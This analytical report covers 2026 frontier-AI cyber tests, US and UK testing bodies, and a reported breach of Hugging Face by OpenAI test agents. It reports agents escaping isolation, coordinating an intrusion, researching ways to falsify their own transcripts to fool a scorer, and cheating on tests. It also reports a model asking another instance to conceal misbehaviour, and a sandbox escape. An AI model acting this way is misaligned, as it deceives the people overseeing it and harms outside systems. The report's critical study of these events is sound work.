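The best public check on Anthropic's claims is the UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The institute built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", in which an attacker must complete 32 steps to take over the whole network, a task it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, and did so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. It also solved 73 percent of the institute's expert-level security puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025.

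With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. The ranking of the models is more certain than the rate, because the average number of steps and the puzzle scores also support it.

The AI Security Institute made the task easier than a real attack. It told the model to attack and gave it access to the network, which a criminal would first have to obtain. The network had no defenders or defensive tools, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would normally set off an alarm. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own once it had access to them, but could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one. A bank executive therefore had reason to worry about a small supplier with poor security, but could not infer from this test that the model would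 break into the bank's own network.

The model failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary computer network that came before the equipment, so the failure was weak evidence that it couldn't attack such equipment.

These results soon became outdated. Mythos Preview had an early version and a stronger one, which Anthropic gave to selected companies on 7 April, and some early comparisons used the weaker version. In the AI Security Institute's tests, the stronger version completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. The rise from three successes to six on "The Last Ones" could be chance, but the first completions of "Cooling Tower" are better evidence of improvement. Both networks were still undefended, so the new results do not show whether the model could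 attack well-defended systems.

### Which result prompted the meeting?

About a week before the announcement, Bessent and Vice President JD Vance questioned the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's parent company and others about the security of AI models and how to respond to cyberattacks. Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026) attributes this to CNBC. According to TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs*, Vance had grown increasingly concerned after a White House briefing on Mythos.

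Anthropic announced the model on Tuesday 7 April. The same day, Bessent and Powell met the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs at the Treasury. JPMorgan Chase's Jamie Dimon could not attend. People familiar with the meeting told Bloomberg that it was meant to make sure banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions (*Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI*, 2026).

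AISI's page is undated, but it refers to the announcement of 7 April. In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, a note of 14 April, the programmer Willison (2026) called the evaluation recently published. The evaluation therefore came out between 7 and 14 April, so it can hardly have prompted the meeting on 7 April, let alone the call a week earlier.

That leaves Anthropic's own findings as a possible reason for the warning. According to a source quoted in Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026), Anthropic had briefed senior officials on the model's abilities before its release. Kevin Hassett, the White House's chief economic adviser, later confirmed on television that Bessent had discussed the cyber risks with the bankers. The timing, the topic and an official's account all fit this explanation, so this is one of the better-supported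 cases of a measurement leading to a decision.

AISI's published evaluation could not have caused the meeting, but the testing behind it might have contributed, because officials may have known about independent results. The law firm Stephenson Harwood says AISI had early access to the model, and Anthropic's system card contains findings from unnamed testers that closely resemble AISI's. Anthropic could have included such findings in its briefings.

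Officials also had reasons for concern other than Mythos. *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) reports that financial institutions had warned that advanced models could threaten the Federal Reserve's payment systems. Banks use one of these, Fedwire, to send each other money. It handled more than $283 trillion in the first quarter of 2026, and the private alternatives could not carry all of that if Fedwire failed. Banks, the Treasury and the Fed had been working for years on other ways to transfer money, and Mythos added to the pressure. The briefing probably explains why officials acted in April, and so urgently, but they were already worried about attacks on the financial system.

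### Warnings and binding rules

Ovais Rehman Shah, a master's student at Cornell Law School, points out in *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, published in the Yale Journal on Regulation, that the meeting produced no rules, written record or public statement. The bankers left with a serious warning but no indication of what it required them to do.

Shah argues that the warning could have legal consequences anyway. If one of the banks later suffers a major attack, shareholders might claim that its directors ignored a clear warning sign. Investors could say that the bank should have disclosed the risk, or a regulator could call its security unreasonable given what it had been told. The argument is speculative, because no court has decided whether a private warning from these two officials can support such claims, but it gives a bank's lawyers a reason to take an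 informal meeting seriously. Shah wants regulators to give attendees a confidential written summary, which each bank would pass to its board's risk committee. The banks would then have to document their response.

The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell sent clients a memo eight days after the meeting, *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), in which it described the danger as one for all companies, including those outside banking.

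Authorities abroad followed within days. On 10 April, Canada's finance ministry and central bank met bank executives to discuss cybersecurity, and a ministry spokesperson confirmed that Anthropic's new model had come up. The Bank of England planned a meeting with senior bank and insurance executives about how they were preparing. The concern also reached the European Central Bank, supervisors in Australia and South Korea, and Canada's bank supervisor, OSFI. The newsletter Market Briefs reported that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, was due to issue a draft in the third quarter of the year. The Board cannot impose rules on banks, so even a finished document would bind them only if national authorities adopted it.

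The meetings in Washington and Ottawa, and the one planned in London, did not themselves require banks to change anything, but banks already had binding duties. Regulators require them to hold capital against possible losses from cyberattacks, and since 2021 the United States has had a rule on when they must report cyber incidents. Supervisors can use powers like these to check whether a bank has acted on a warning, without waiting for a law on AI. Outsiders cannot easily tell how often this has happened, because bank supervision is mostly confidential.

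### Who could use the model

Anthropic gave selected organisations the model so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and says more than 40 other organisations had access. JPMorgan, whose chief executive missed the meeting, was the only bank named and so the only large bank known to have the model in April.

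The Treasury began asking for access within about a week of the meeting, according to Semafor. On 17 April, Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026) reported that Treasury and other agencies wanted to join the list and that a deal could come soon.

The Federal Reserve waited much longer for access. *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026), a CNBC article reposted by ChinaTechNews, reports that the Fed still lacked access on 15 July, more than three months after its chair helped deliver the warning. In June, Anthropic had extended access to over 150 more organisations in 15 countries, but not to the Fed. Kevin Warsh, Powell's successor, told the Senate that he had been asking for access to Mythos and other new models, for the Fed and for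 other institutions. "We are not the deciders as to who has access," he said. CNBC could not establish whether the Fed got access afterwards.

During the delay, the Fed could still install security updates and use other tools to look for flaws, but it could not use Mythos to search its own software, including the payment systems that had worried banks. It also had to supervise banks' responses to a model it could not try. Anthropic chose the first users, and Warsh's answer suggests that other parts of the government had become involved in deciding who would get access next.

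### The executive order of 2 June

An early draft of Trump's executive order on AI included a 90-day government review of advanced models. The administration postponed the order in May. The version Trump signed on 2 June instead has a voluntary 30-day window and classified benchmarking, in which the government tests models and keeps the results secret. According to Mueller, the order also puts the Treasury in charge of a new clearinghouse for cyber risks.

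One reading is that the administration reversed its policy. Vance had championed deregulation of AI. When the bank meeting became public in April, Semafor's *Fed, Treasury summon Wall Street chiefs over AI fears* (2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that the White House was still pursuing an industry-friendly policy. People who spoke to Mueller said that over the next two months Bessent steered the administration away from its hands-off approach and helped shape the order. In July, *Anthropic's Mythos* (Kutler and Weldon, 2026) said the administration had altered its "anti-intervention posture."

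The other reading is that the order changed little. The review is voluntary, so a company that wants to avoid scrutiny can still decline it, and one that accepts gives the government a third of the review time proposed in the first draft. Leading developers were already cooperating before the order. Anthropic had let government testers examine Claude Opus 4 in 2025, and it discussed Mythos with CAISI and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. For these companies, the order mostly wrote down an existing practice.

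The second reading describes the order itself better. Officials had plainly become more willing to intervene, but the order did not impose a duty on AI companies. Better evidence of a reversal came later in June, when the Commerce Department temporarily used export controls to block Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the successors to Mythos Preview.

Anthropic's measurements are also less clearly responsible for the order than for the meeting. Eight weeks had passed, and bankers, AI companies and officials had all had time to press their own interests. Mueller gives weight to both Mythos and the banks' warnings about payment systems. The results may have persuaded Bessent that the government needed a review process without determining how strict it would be. Its terms still changed considerably, from 90 days to 30, after officials had accepted that there was a problem.

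Classified testing also makes the effects of measurement harder to trace. If a secret result leads a company to delay a model, outsiders may see the delay without learning the reason. If officials ignore a worrying result, outsiders may never learn of it.

### Was the danger exaggerated?

Like OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra, Anthropic's warning was good advertising. Anthropic planned to charge the Glasswing participants for the model once they had used up $100 million in free credits. It also had a political reason to be useful to the US government. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after a dispute over how the military could use its technology, and within days of the announcement other departments were asking for Mythos. Fortune (2026) reported that when an interviewer asked Dimon and Amodei in May whether the alarm was justified, neither answered directly. Amodei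 called the risks "very real" and then explained how the world could end up safer.

These incentives make independent evidence useful. AISI's tests provide some, since the institute sells no models and had run comparable tests on earlier systems since 2023. The tests support Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview was a clear advance at attacking weakly defended networks, but they don't show that it could break into a well-protected bank.

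Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, looked at the two skills separately in June. For exploits, it combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some of the scores came from Anthropic, but Anthropic had built only one of the four sets of tests behind much of the improvement. Epoch also found problems with some of the comparisons that sceptics had used to argue that the two models were about equally good. Some used the early version of Mythos, and others used benchmarks on which both models were near the maximum.

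The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142 percent above the 2025 average in April and 262 percent above it in May. The new model may not explain the whole rise, because these organisations had also sharply increased their spending on looking for flaws, and older models might have found many of them with the same budget. A security start-up, AISLE, claimed that some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. This only partly undermines Anthropic's claim, because recognising a known flaw is easier than finding it in a large program.

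The clearest counterexample is curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its maintainers had reportedly checked it with several AI tools before Mythos Preview examined it. The model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. Curl is among the most thoroughly checked programs in the world, so there may have been little left to find. A bank's older internal software has probably been checked far less. Mozilla, by contrast, considered the model as good as elite security researchers, although the model had not found any entirely new kind of flaw.

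The evidence therefore supports Anthropic's claims about exploits fairly well, and its claims about finding flaws less clearly. No test could show that the alarm in April was proportionate, because that also depends on how well banks defend themselves and how soon attackers would have an equally good model. A 3 June letter to Bessent, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), refers to a prediction that other organisations would introduce similar models within 18 months. If that was roughly right, officials were justified in warning banks early, even though nobody had shown that Mythos could defeat a bank's defences. A warning takes little effort, and old banking software can take a long time to repair.

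### Why officials moved so quickly

Anthropic's results described a specific threat, which a finance minister can act on more easily than a model's score on a virology test. Banks use the operating systems and browsers in which the model had found flaws, so seeing how they might be harmed required no special theory about AI. None of Anthropic's published examples concerned a particular financial institution, but one involved a malicious website reading data from another site, such as the victim's bank.

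The danger also fell within the duties of people who could act, whereas with many AI risks officials first have to argue about which department is responsible. Regulators consider all the banks at the meeting important to the stability of the whole financial system. Several people told Bloomberg that Powell's presence showed the concern was that stability, not the administration's quarrel with Anthropic.

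Bessent and Powell could also add this urgent issue to existing discussions with the banks, without creating a new forum. Many of the bankers were already in Washington for a meeting of the Financial Services Forum, a lobby group for the largest banks. The Fed's examiners know the banks' operations well, and regulators had been discussing cyberattacks with banks for years. "It's been our biggest risk for years," Dimon said of cybersecurity in May.

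Finally, the banks could do something about it. AISI advised installing security updates regularly, restricting who can use which systems, setting those systems up securely and keeping full logs. Banks could start on all of this without access to Mythos. They could also spend more on searching for flaws. The model's performance was still improving at the largest computing budget AISI tried. Willison reports Drew Breunig's argument that defenders would therefore need to spend more on finding flaws than attackers spend on exploiting them. This would favour large banks over small ones, which may need help from their software suppliers.

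The officials' first step was also easy. A private meeting needed no legislation, took a few hours of the bank chief executives' time and didn't restrict any AI company. The proposed 90-day review would have required much more of developers, and the administration weakened that part of the response.

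## Whether government testers may publish their results

In April 2026, within a week of Anthropic announcing Claude Mythos Preview, AISI published its test of the model, which gave banks and foreign regulators an independent account of the danger. Two months later, White House officials told CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, to stop publishing assessments, although CAISI kept testing models for the government. AISI continued to publish, but in September Anthropic released a new Mythos model without letting AISI test it first.

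### The two testing bodies

Both institutes date from November 2023. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick removed "safety" from the name of the American institute, now called CAISI. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* describes a shift towards competitiveness and foreign threats. CAISI's tasks include making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified tests of capabilities that could endanger national security.

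The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also counts half of a two-year, $10 million loan, which brings CAISI's total to $15 million a year, and concludes that AISI has almost six times as much. By either comparison, AISI has roughly $80 million to $90 million a year.

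| | CAISI | AISI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parent body | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| Yearly funding | $10 million, or $15 million with the loan | About $80 million to $90 million |
| Staff | Less than a third of AISI's | More than three times CAISI's |
| Legal power over AI companies | None | None |
| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary | Voluntary |
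| Publication | Mostly halted since June 2026 | Continuing in September 2026 |

AISI also has better connections within its government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that CAISI found. Transformer takes this as a sign that AISI has been better at the work. But the cards would look the same if CAISI had found weaknesses and kept them confidential, so they are weak evidence of how skilled its staff are.

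### CAISI's public tests of DeepSeek

In September 2025, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and others it had built with universities and other federal agencies. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark.

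The differences in security were larger. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker feeds an AI agent instructions that divert it from the user's task. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model followed such instructions 12 times as often as the American ones. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. NIST's announcement doesn't give the underlying rates, so the comparison could be 12 percent against 1 percent or 60 percent against 5 percent.

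CAISI also asked the models 190 questions about Chinese history and politics, in English and Chinese, according to the technology site iHLS. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

Officials mostly used the results to support positions they already held. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models, and Lutnick presented the report as proof that "American AI dominates." Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quotes Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman, who hoped the report would bring "more bipartisan support" for a bill to ban DeepSeek on government devices. The bill was older than the report, so the report was being used to justify a decision already made. The security findings could still have persuaded colleagues who had seen the bill only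 as hostility to China.

CAISI's later reports were less convenient for the administration. In the 2025 test, a comparable American model cost 35 percent less to run than DeepSeek's best model. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), published on 1 May, found that DeepSeek's new model was cheaper than its closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks.

The V4 Pro evaluation also checked the developer's own claims. DeepSeek's figures made the model look about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI had committed to its set of benchmarks in advance and put the gap at about eight months. The main differences were on tests whose questions outsiders could not easily study:

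| Benchmark | Are the questions public? | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Yes | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Yes | 81% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Mostly not | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench (software) | No | 78% | 44% |

DeepSeek may have trained on material close to the public questions, or it may have chosen to report the tests its model did well on. The secret tests also measure somewhat different skills, so the table isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

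To combine the benchmarks, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations called item response theory, which estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the chance that the model solves it is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then converted ability to a points scale on which every additional 200 points triples the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task were about 12.5 times V4 Pro's (3^(460/200)). On a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time (12.5 / 13.5). The method assumes that one number can describe a model's ability in every subject, which is a considerable simplification.

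### The halt in June

People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that White House officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while the administration put the June executive order on voluntary reviews into effect. The instruction came about a week after Trump signed the order, according to the article, which Hindustan Times republished as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

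In its statement to the newspaper, the White House praised Cairncross but did not explain the halt. The article connects the halt to national security. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had wanted security to count for more in testing, and models such as Mythos had proved able to carry out cyberattacks. That would give officials reason to be cautious, because a detailed assessment could reveal to an attacker which safeguard to try first, or to a rival government how far American models had come.

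Control of the testing was also in dispute. Some officials saw the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over the testing. Others were annoyed that the order seemed to give a new group the work CAISI was already doing. In May the White House had told CAISI to take down an announcement of its work with Microsoft, Google and xAI, and a national-security memo in June left CAISI out of its section on AI threats.

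OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, argued for preserving the unit's role and giving it more money. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, warned that overzealous testing by anyone could slow down new products, a concern that applies to secret tests as much as to public ones.

### One report after the halt

On 23 July, CAISI and AISI published the results of a joint test of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI (NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)). In "The Last Ones", the simulated company network that AISI had used to test Mythos Preview, K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It took over the whole network in one of ten attempts. In a separate test on 41 browser flaws, K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best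 models did so on about 20. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

Moonshot planned to release K3's weights by 27 July. After that, anyone with enough computing power could run similar tests, so keeping the results secret would have protected very little. This may be why officials made an exception, though nobody has confirmed it.

The joint report covered only cyber capabilities. In August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick to ask why CAISI's recent evaluations no longer included results on censorship and party talking points in Chinese models. The Action Plan had required CAISI to examine the models for both. Khanna asked for an answer by 1 September.

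Khanna also quoted the finding about K3's safeguards and asked what the Commerce Department would do about it. Members of Congress can ask such questions only if they have seen the results.

### The restriction on Mythos and Fable

Later in June, the Commerce Department blocked Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export controls, which are rules on what American companies may supply to foreigners. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that the department was concerned that people could bypass the models' safeguards. The department had restored access by early September.

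This measure was much stronger than the April warning to banks, and CAISI belongs to the department that took it. Yet Transformer reports that CAISI's tests seem to have had little influence. CAISI's director at the time, Chris Fall, had reportedly received a briefing on the technical capabilities, and his office seems to have tested the model days before it went offline. But Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle among people close to the president, including Sacks, Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

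The evidence for this is mostly about who took part. Transformer cites a Politico list of seven officials who weighed in when the White House first responded. The list includes Cairncross, Bessent, Lutnick and the head of export controls, but nobody from CAISI. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday. Bessent and Wiles then pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access. This suggests political support mattered at the end as well as at the start.

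CAISI therefore probably did not drive the decision, but its results could still have played a role. Lutnick or the head of export controls could have read a CAISI report before the discussions began. The department also said it was concerned that people could get around the safeguards, which CAISI knows how to test, as it had shown with DeepSeek. Some measurement may therefore have prompted the restriction even if CAISI's did not. Comparing CAISI's findings with the department's reasons would help settle this, but the halt on publication was already in force.

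### The unpublished framework

The June order gave officials until 1 August to complete a framework for reviewing advanced models before release. A White House official quoted in Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* said they met the deadline. The administration then briefed several large AI companies. Axios reported on 4 August that the administration would not publish the framework, and CBS News reported on 10 September that the White House still had not published it.

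Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* lists what the public would not learn, including which companies the framework covers, how the government judges a model, and which "trusted partners" get early access. The article says details useful for a cyberattack should stay classified, but argues there is no reason to hide definitions and criteria.

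Keeping the questions secret can improve a test, as with PortBench, but developers can still know the rules, as students do before an examination. In this case the largest developers have seen the rules and many others have not. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were largely absent from the preview and that a coalition of groups from the left and right wants the document published. A small company has to decide whether to volunteer for a review without knowing what the reviewers will look for.

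By November the testing unit had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but still had no permanent director. The White House had removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days in April, and Fall had resigned in July. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the unit's staff to report informally to a White House office.

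Critics of that arrangement fear that officials could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the unit more attention and money. The same office might fund more tests and also discourage unwelcome conclusions. The Associated Press cites no case of altered findings, but outsiders would have trouble spotting one while the reports stay secret.

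### AISI's reports and Mythos 5.1

The AI Security Institute (AISI) kept publishing throughout this period. In July it released results for two models with public weights, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on short cyber tasks and simulated networks. In August it reported on AI agents that had taken unsanctioned actions on the internet, and in September it described how GPT-6 Astra had attacked simulated systems outside its assignment.

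The September report is the one CAISI seems least likely to have published under the halt, because it named a leading American product and gave an unflattering result for it. OpenAI had still let AISI test Astra before release, which is some evidence that companies will tolerate a tester that publishes its results.

Anthropic had also been giving AISI its models. But in early September it released Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, without submitting it to the institute. Jones, relying on a Financial Times report, says this was the first time the company had released a model without doing so. American vetting organisations did get the model.

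Anthropic announced that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of US organisations" and that it was working with the American government to extend access to more partners in the US and abroad. The announcement did not specifically explain why AISI had been left out. The British government replied that AISI "continues to collaborate closely" with companies including Anthropic.

The statement suggests that the US government had a say in who got the model. After the summer's export controls, Anthropic had good reason to be careful about giving a similar model to a foreign government, even a friendly one. That would explain the omission even if Anthropic did not dislike AISI's reports. Alternatively, Anthropic may have been able to arrange access but chosen not to wait. In either case, AISI could not compel access, because British law does not require developers to submit models.

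### What secrecy protects and what it costs

Government tests can be useful without publication. CAISI can still tell a company about a flaw, and the company can fix it before release. Officials can learn about a dangerous model early, and testers may write more frankly if the developer's customers and foreign intelligence services won't read the report. When testers discover a new way around a model's safeguards, they are plainly right to keep the details private at least until the developer has fixed the weakness.

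Little of this requires withholding whole assessments. The Kimi K3 report gave success rates and the number of steps completed but left out working attack code. AISI does the same, even though it works closely with Britain's security agencies and in 2025 appointed an interim director who had previously worked at GCHQ, the communications intelligence agency. Close ties to security services evidently don't rule out regular publication, though they could still affect what AISI leaves out.

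Keeping results private also does not guarantee influence over officials. CAISI's work on Mythos and Fable was private, yet it seems to have had little influence compared with the views of people with better access to the president. This episode weakens the idea that a testing body gains influence inside government by giving up its public role, though one case can't show that private results never persuade anyone.

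Everyone outside that circle loses information. A bank supervisor in a small country probably can't build its own simulated network, and a hospital choosing an AI agent can't measure how easily attackers could hijack the agent. Researchers can't look for mistakes in a method they haven't seen. Before CAISI's May report, readers had DeepSeek's figures, which made V4 Pro look about six months more advanced than CAISI found it to be. American companies also report their own scores, and a secret check doesn't correct the scores the public sees.

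CAISI could publish a cryptographic hash of each confidential report, as Anthropic did for unpatched software flaws, and release the report once the danger had passed. Readers could then check that the findings had not been altered since the hash was published, but this would not prevent pressure on the staff before they finished writing.

A tester that publishes its results may also lose access, because a developer that expects an embarrassing report can decline to take part next time. CAISI largely avoided this problem in its reports on DeepSeek and Kimi because those developers release their weights. It ran DeepSeek's V4 Pro on rented computers without needing the company's cooperation. The most capable American models are closed, so both institutes depend on the goodwill of the companies whose results matter most. Private testing firms are in the same position. The Associated Press notes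 that AI companies can limit their access or do without their evaluations.

Two American proposals would change part of this. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee was working on in June, would write CAISI's existing role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. That would make the unit harder to sideline but leave developers free to refuse a test. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million and let CAISI license private auditors. Frontier companies would have to hire one, although Transformer notes that they would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. The draft's sponsors had not introduced it by the summer, and in Transformer's view a clause overriding state laws left it almost no chance of passing in the current Congress.

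## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026

Neither AISI nor CAISI can make a company submit a model, so companies do much of the most revealing testing themselves. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into Hugging Face, the company that runs a website where researchers share models and data. Within two months, OpenAI had paused some of its training, and a state attorney general and a US senator were investigating. Earlier published tests had pointed to parts of this behaviour but drew much weaker responses.

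### What the August reports established

The evaluation was ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran it on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model it never meant to release, with some safeguards switched off to see what the models could do. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they got online, exchanged messages, and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

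Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The company had already reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 20 July, OpenAI connected its own agents to the attack, and it announced this the next day.

On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The same day, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, published their own findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They counted roughly 1,200 agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. In a short summary with the same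 title, Greenblatt (2026) attributes only about 5 percent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol and most of the rest to the unreleased model.

Many of the agents had tasks they could not solve honestly. The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks mentioned in the agents' messages. The agents soon found a way to produce correct answers without doing the work, but their written reasoning shows they expected the automatic scorer to reject answers obtained this way. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how answers were obtained, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

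OpenAI missed several chances to stop the breach. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and getting internet access it was not supposed to have. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call let it continue. After an outage in early July, OpenAI made repairs and resumed its cyber evaluations. The OpenAI technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the summary published the same day says they "should have".

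OpenAI set the dates that the outside investigation covered, agreed on seven questions with the investigators, and could redact non-public information. The investigation did not cover the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or its handling of the incident. The investigators spent six days on site and had to rely on AI agents to read most of the transcripts. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. The counts come largely from stored messages, so they are more certain than the account of why the agents in the transcripts acted as they did.

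### What earlier tests had warned of

In hindsight, almost any worrying result can look like a prediction of the breach. A fair comparison uses only findings that were public before the attack and is based on how much of the breach each one described.

OpenAI had described the same general problem a decade earlier in a game-playing agent that circled a boat-racing course, collecting the same targets over and over instead of finishing the race. Researchers use the term reward hacking for getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Companies have mostly responded by fixing each case they find, and OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of those it has observed.

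Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported in December 2024 that several models would sometimes try to disable oversight or mislead people. Fortune (2026) mentioned these results the day after OpenAI's disclosure. Some people had disputed whether such tests were sound. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher at Cambridge, told Fortune that the breach showed no sign of scheming, five weeks before a public report on the transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had researched ways to falsify their own transcripts, and that more than 7 percent of the transcripts contained small, obvious tests of one method. The agents' methods resembled scheming more than their aims did, since they were trying to fool the scorer and, according to Greenblatt, only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

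In April 2026 Anthropic reported that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had escaped a restricted test environment and emailed a researcher. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* treated this as a warning about controlling such models. Anthropic's main stated reason for withholding the model was the model's skill at exploiting software, though The Next Web's *Anthropic's most capable AI escaped its sandbox and emailed a researcher* (2026) presented the escape as the reason. A simulated user had told the model to try to escape, which makes the escape less surprising than the headline suggests.

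The closest published warning was METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which came out in May. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for the report. METR examined whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning agents that run without people's knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents could plausibly start a small one but could not make it very hard to shut down. In *Landmark new METR report*, 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, quotes METR's finding that agents "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. The visible response was mostly discussion, and METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

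Besides the record cheating rate, METR's 26 June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned OpenAI's disclosure that the model had tried to instruct another instance to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* cited OpenAI's finding, from the system card, that in about 0.25 percent of simulated coding tasks the model did something a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. OpenAI described the absolute number as low and advised users to supervise long tasks.

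At that rate, 25 of every 10,000 runs would be bad, and OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its July experiments. The rate came from different work, so it doesn't show how many would misbehave on ExploitGym. It also counts each task separately, whereas in July one agent's discovery could spread to hundreds of others.

METR called OpenAI's detection and reporting of the model's misconduct "a reassuring sign", partly because the company monitored its internal use of models extensively. But the monitors that read agents' reasoning were not running on the evaluations that led to the breach. METR had praised the monitoring of ordinary internal work and wasn't wrong about what it had seen, but a reader could have taken more comfort from the statement than it justified. The alert that OpenAI's staff decided not to act on came the day after METR's statement.

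| Feature of the breach | Nearest earlier published finding | Match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents cheat on hard tests | METR, May and June | Close |
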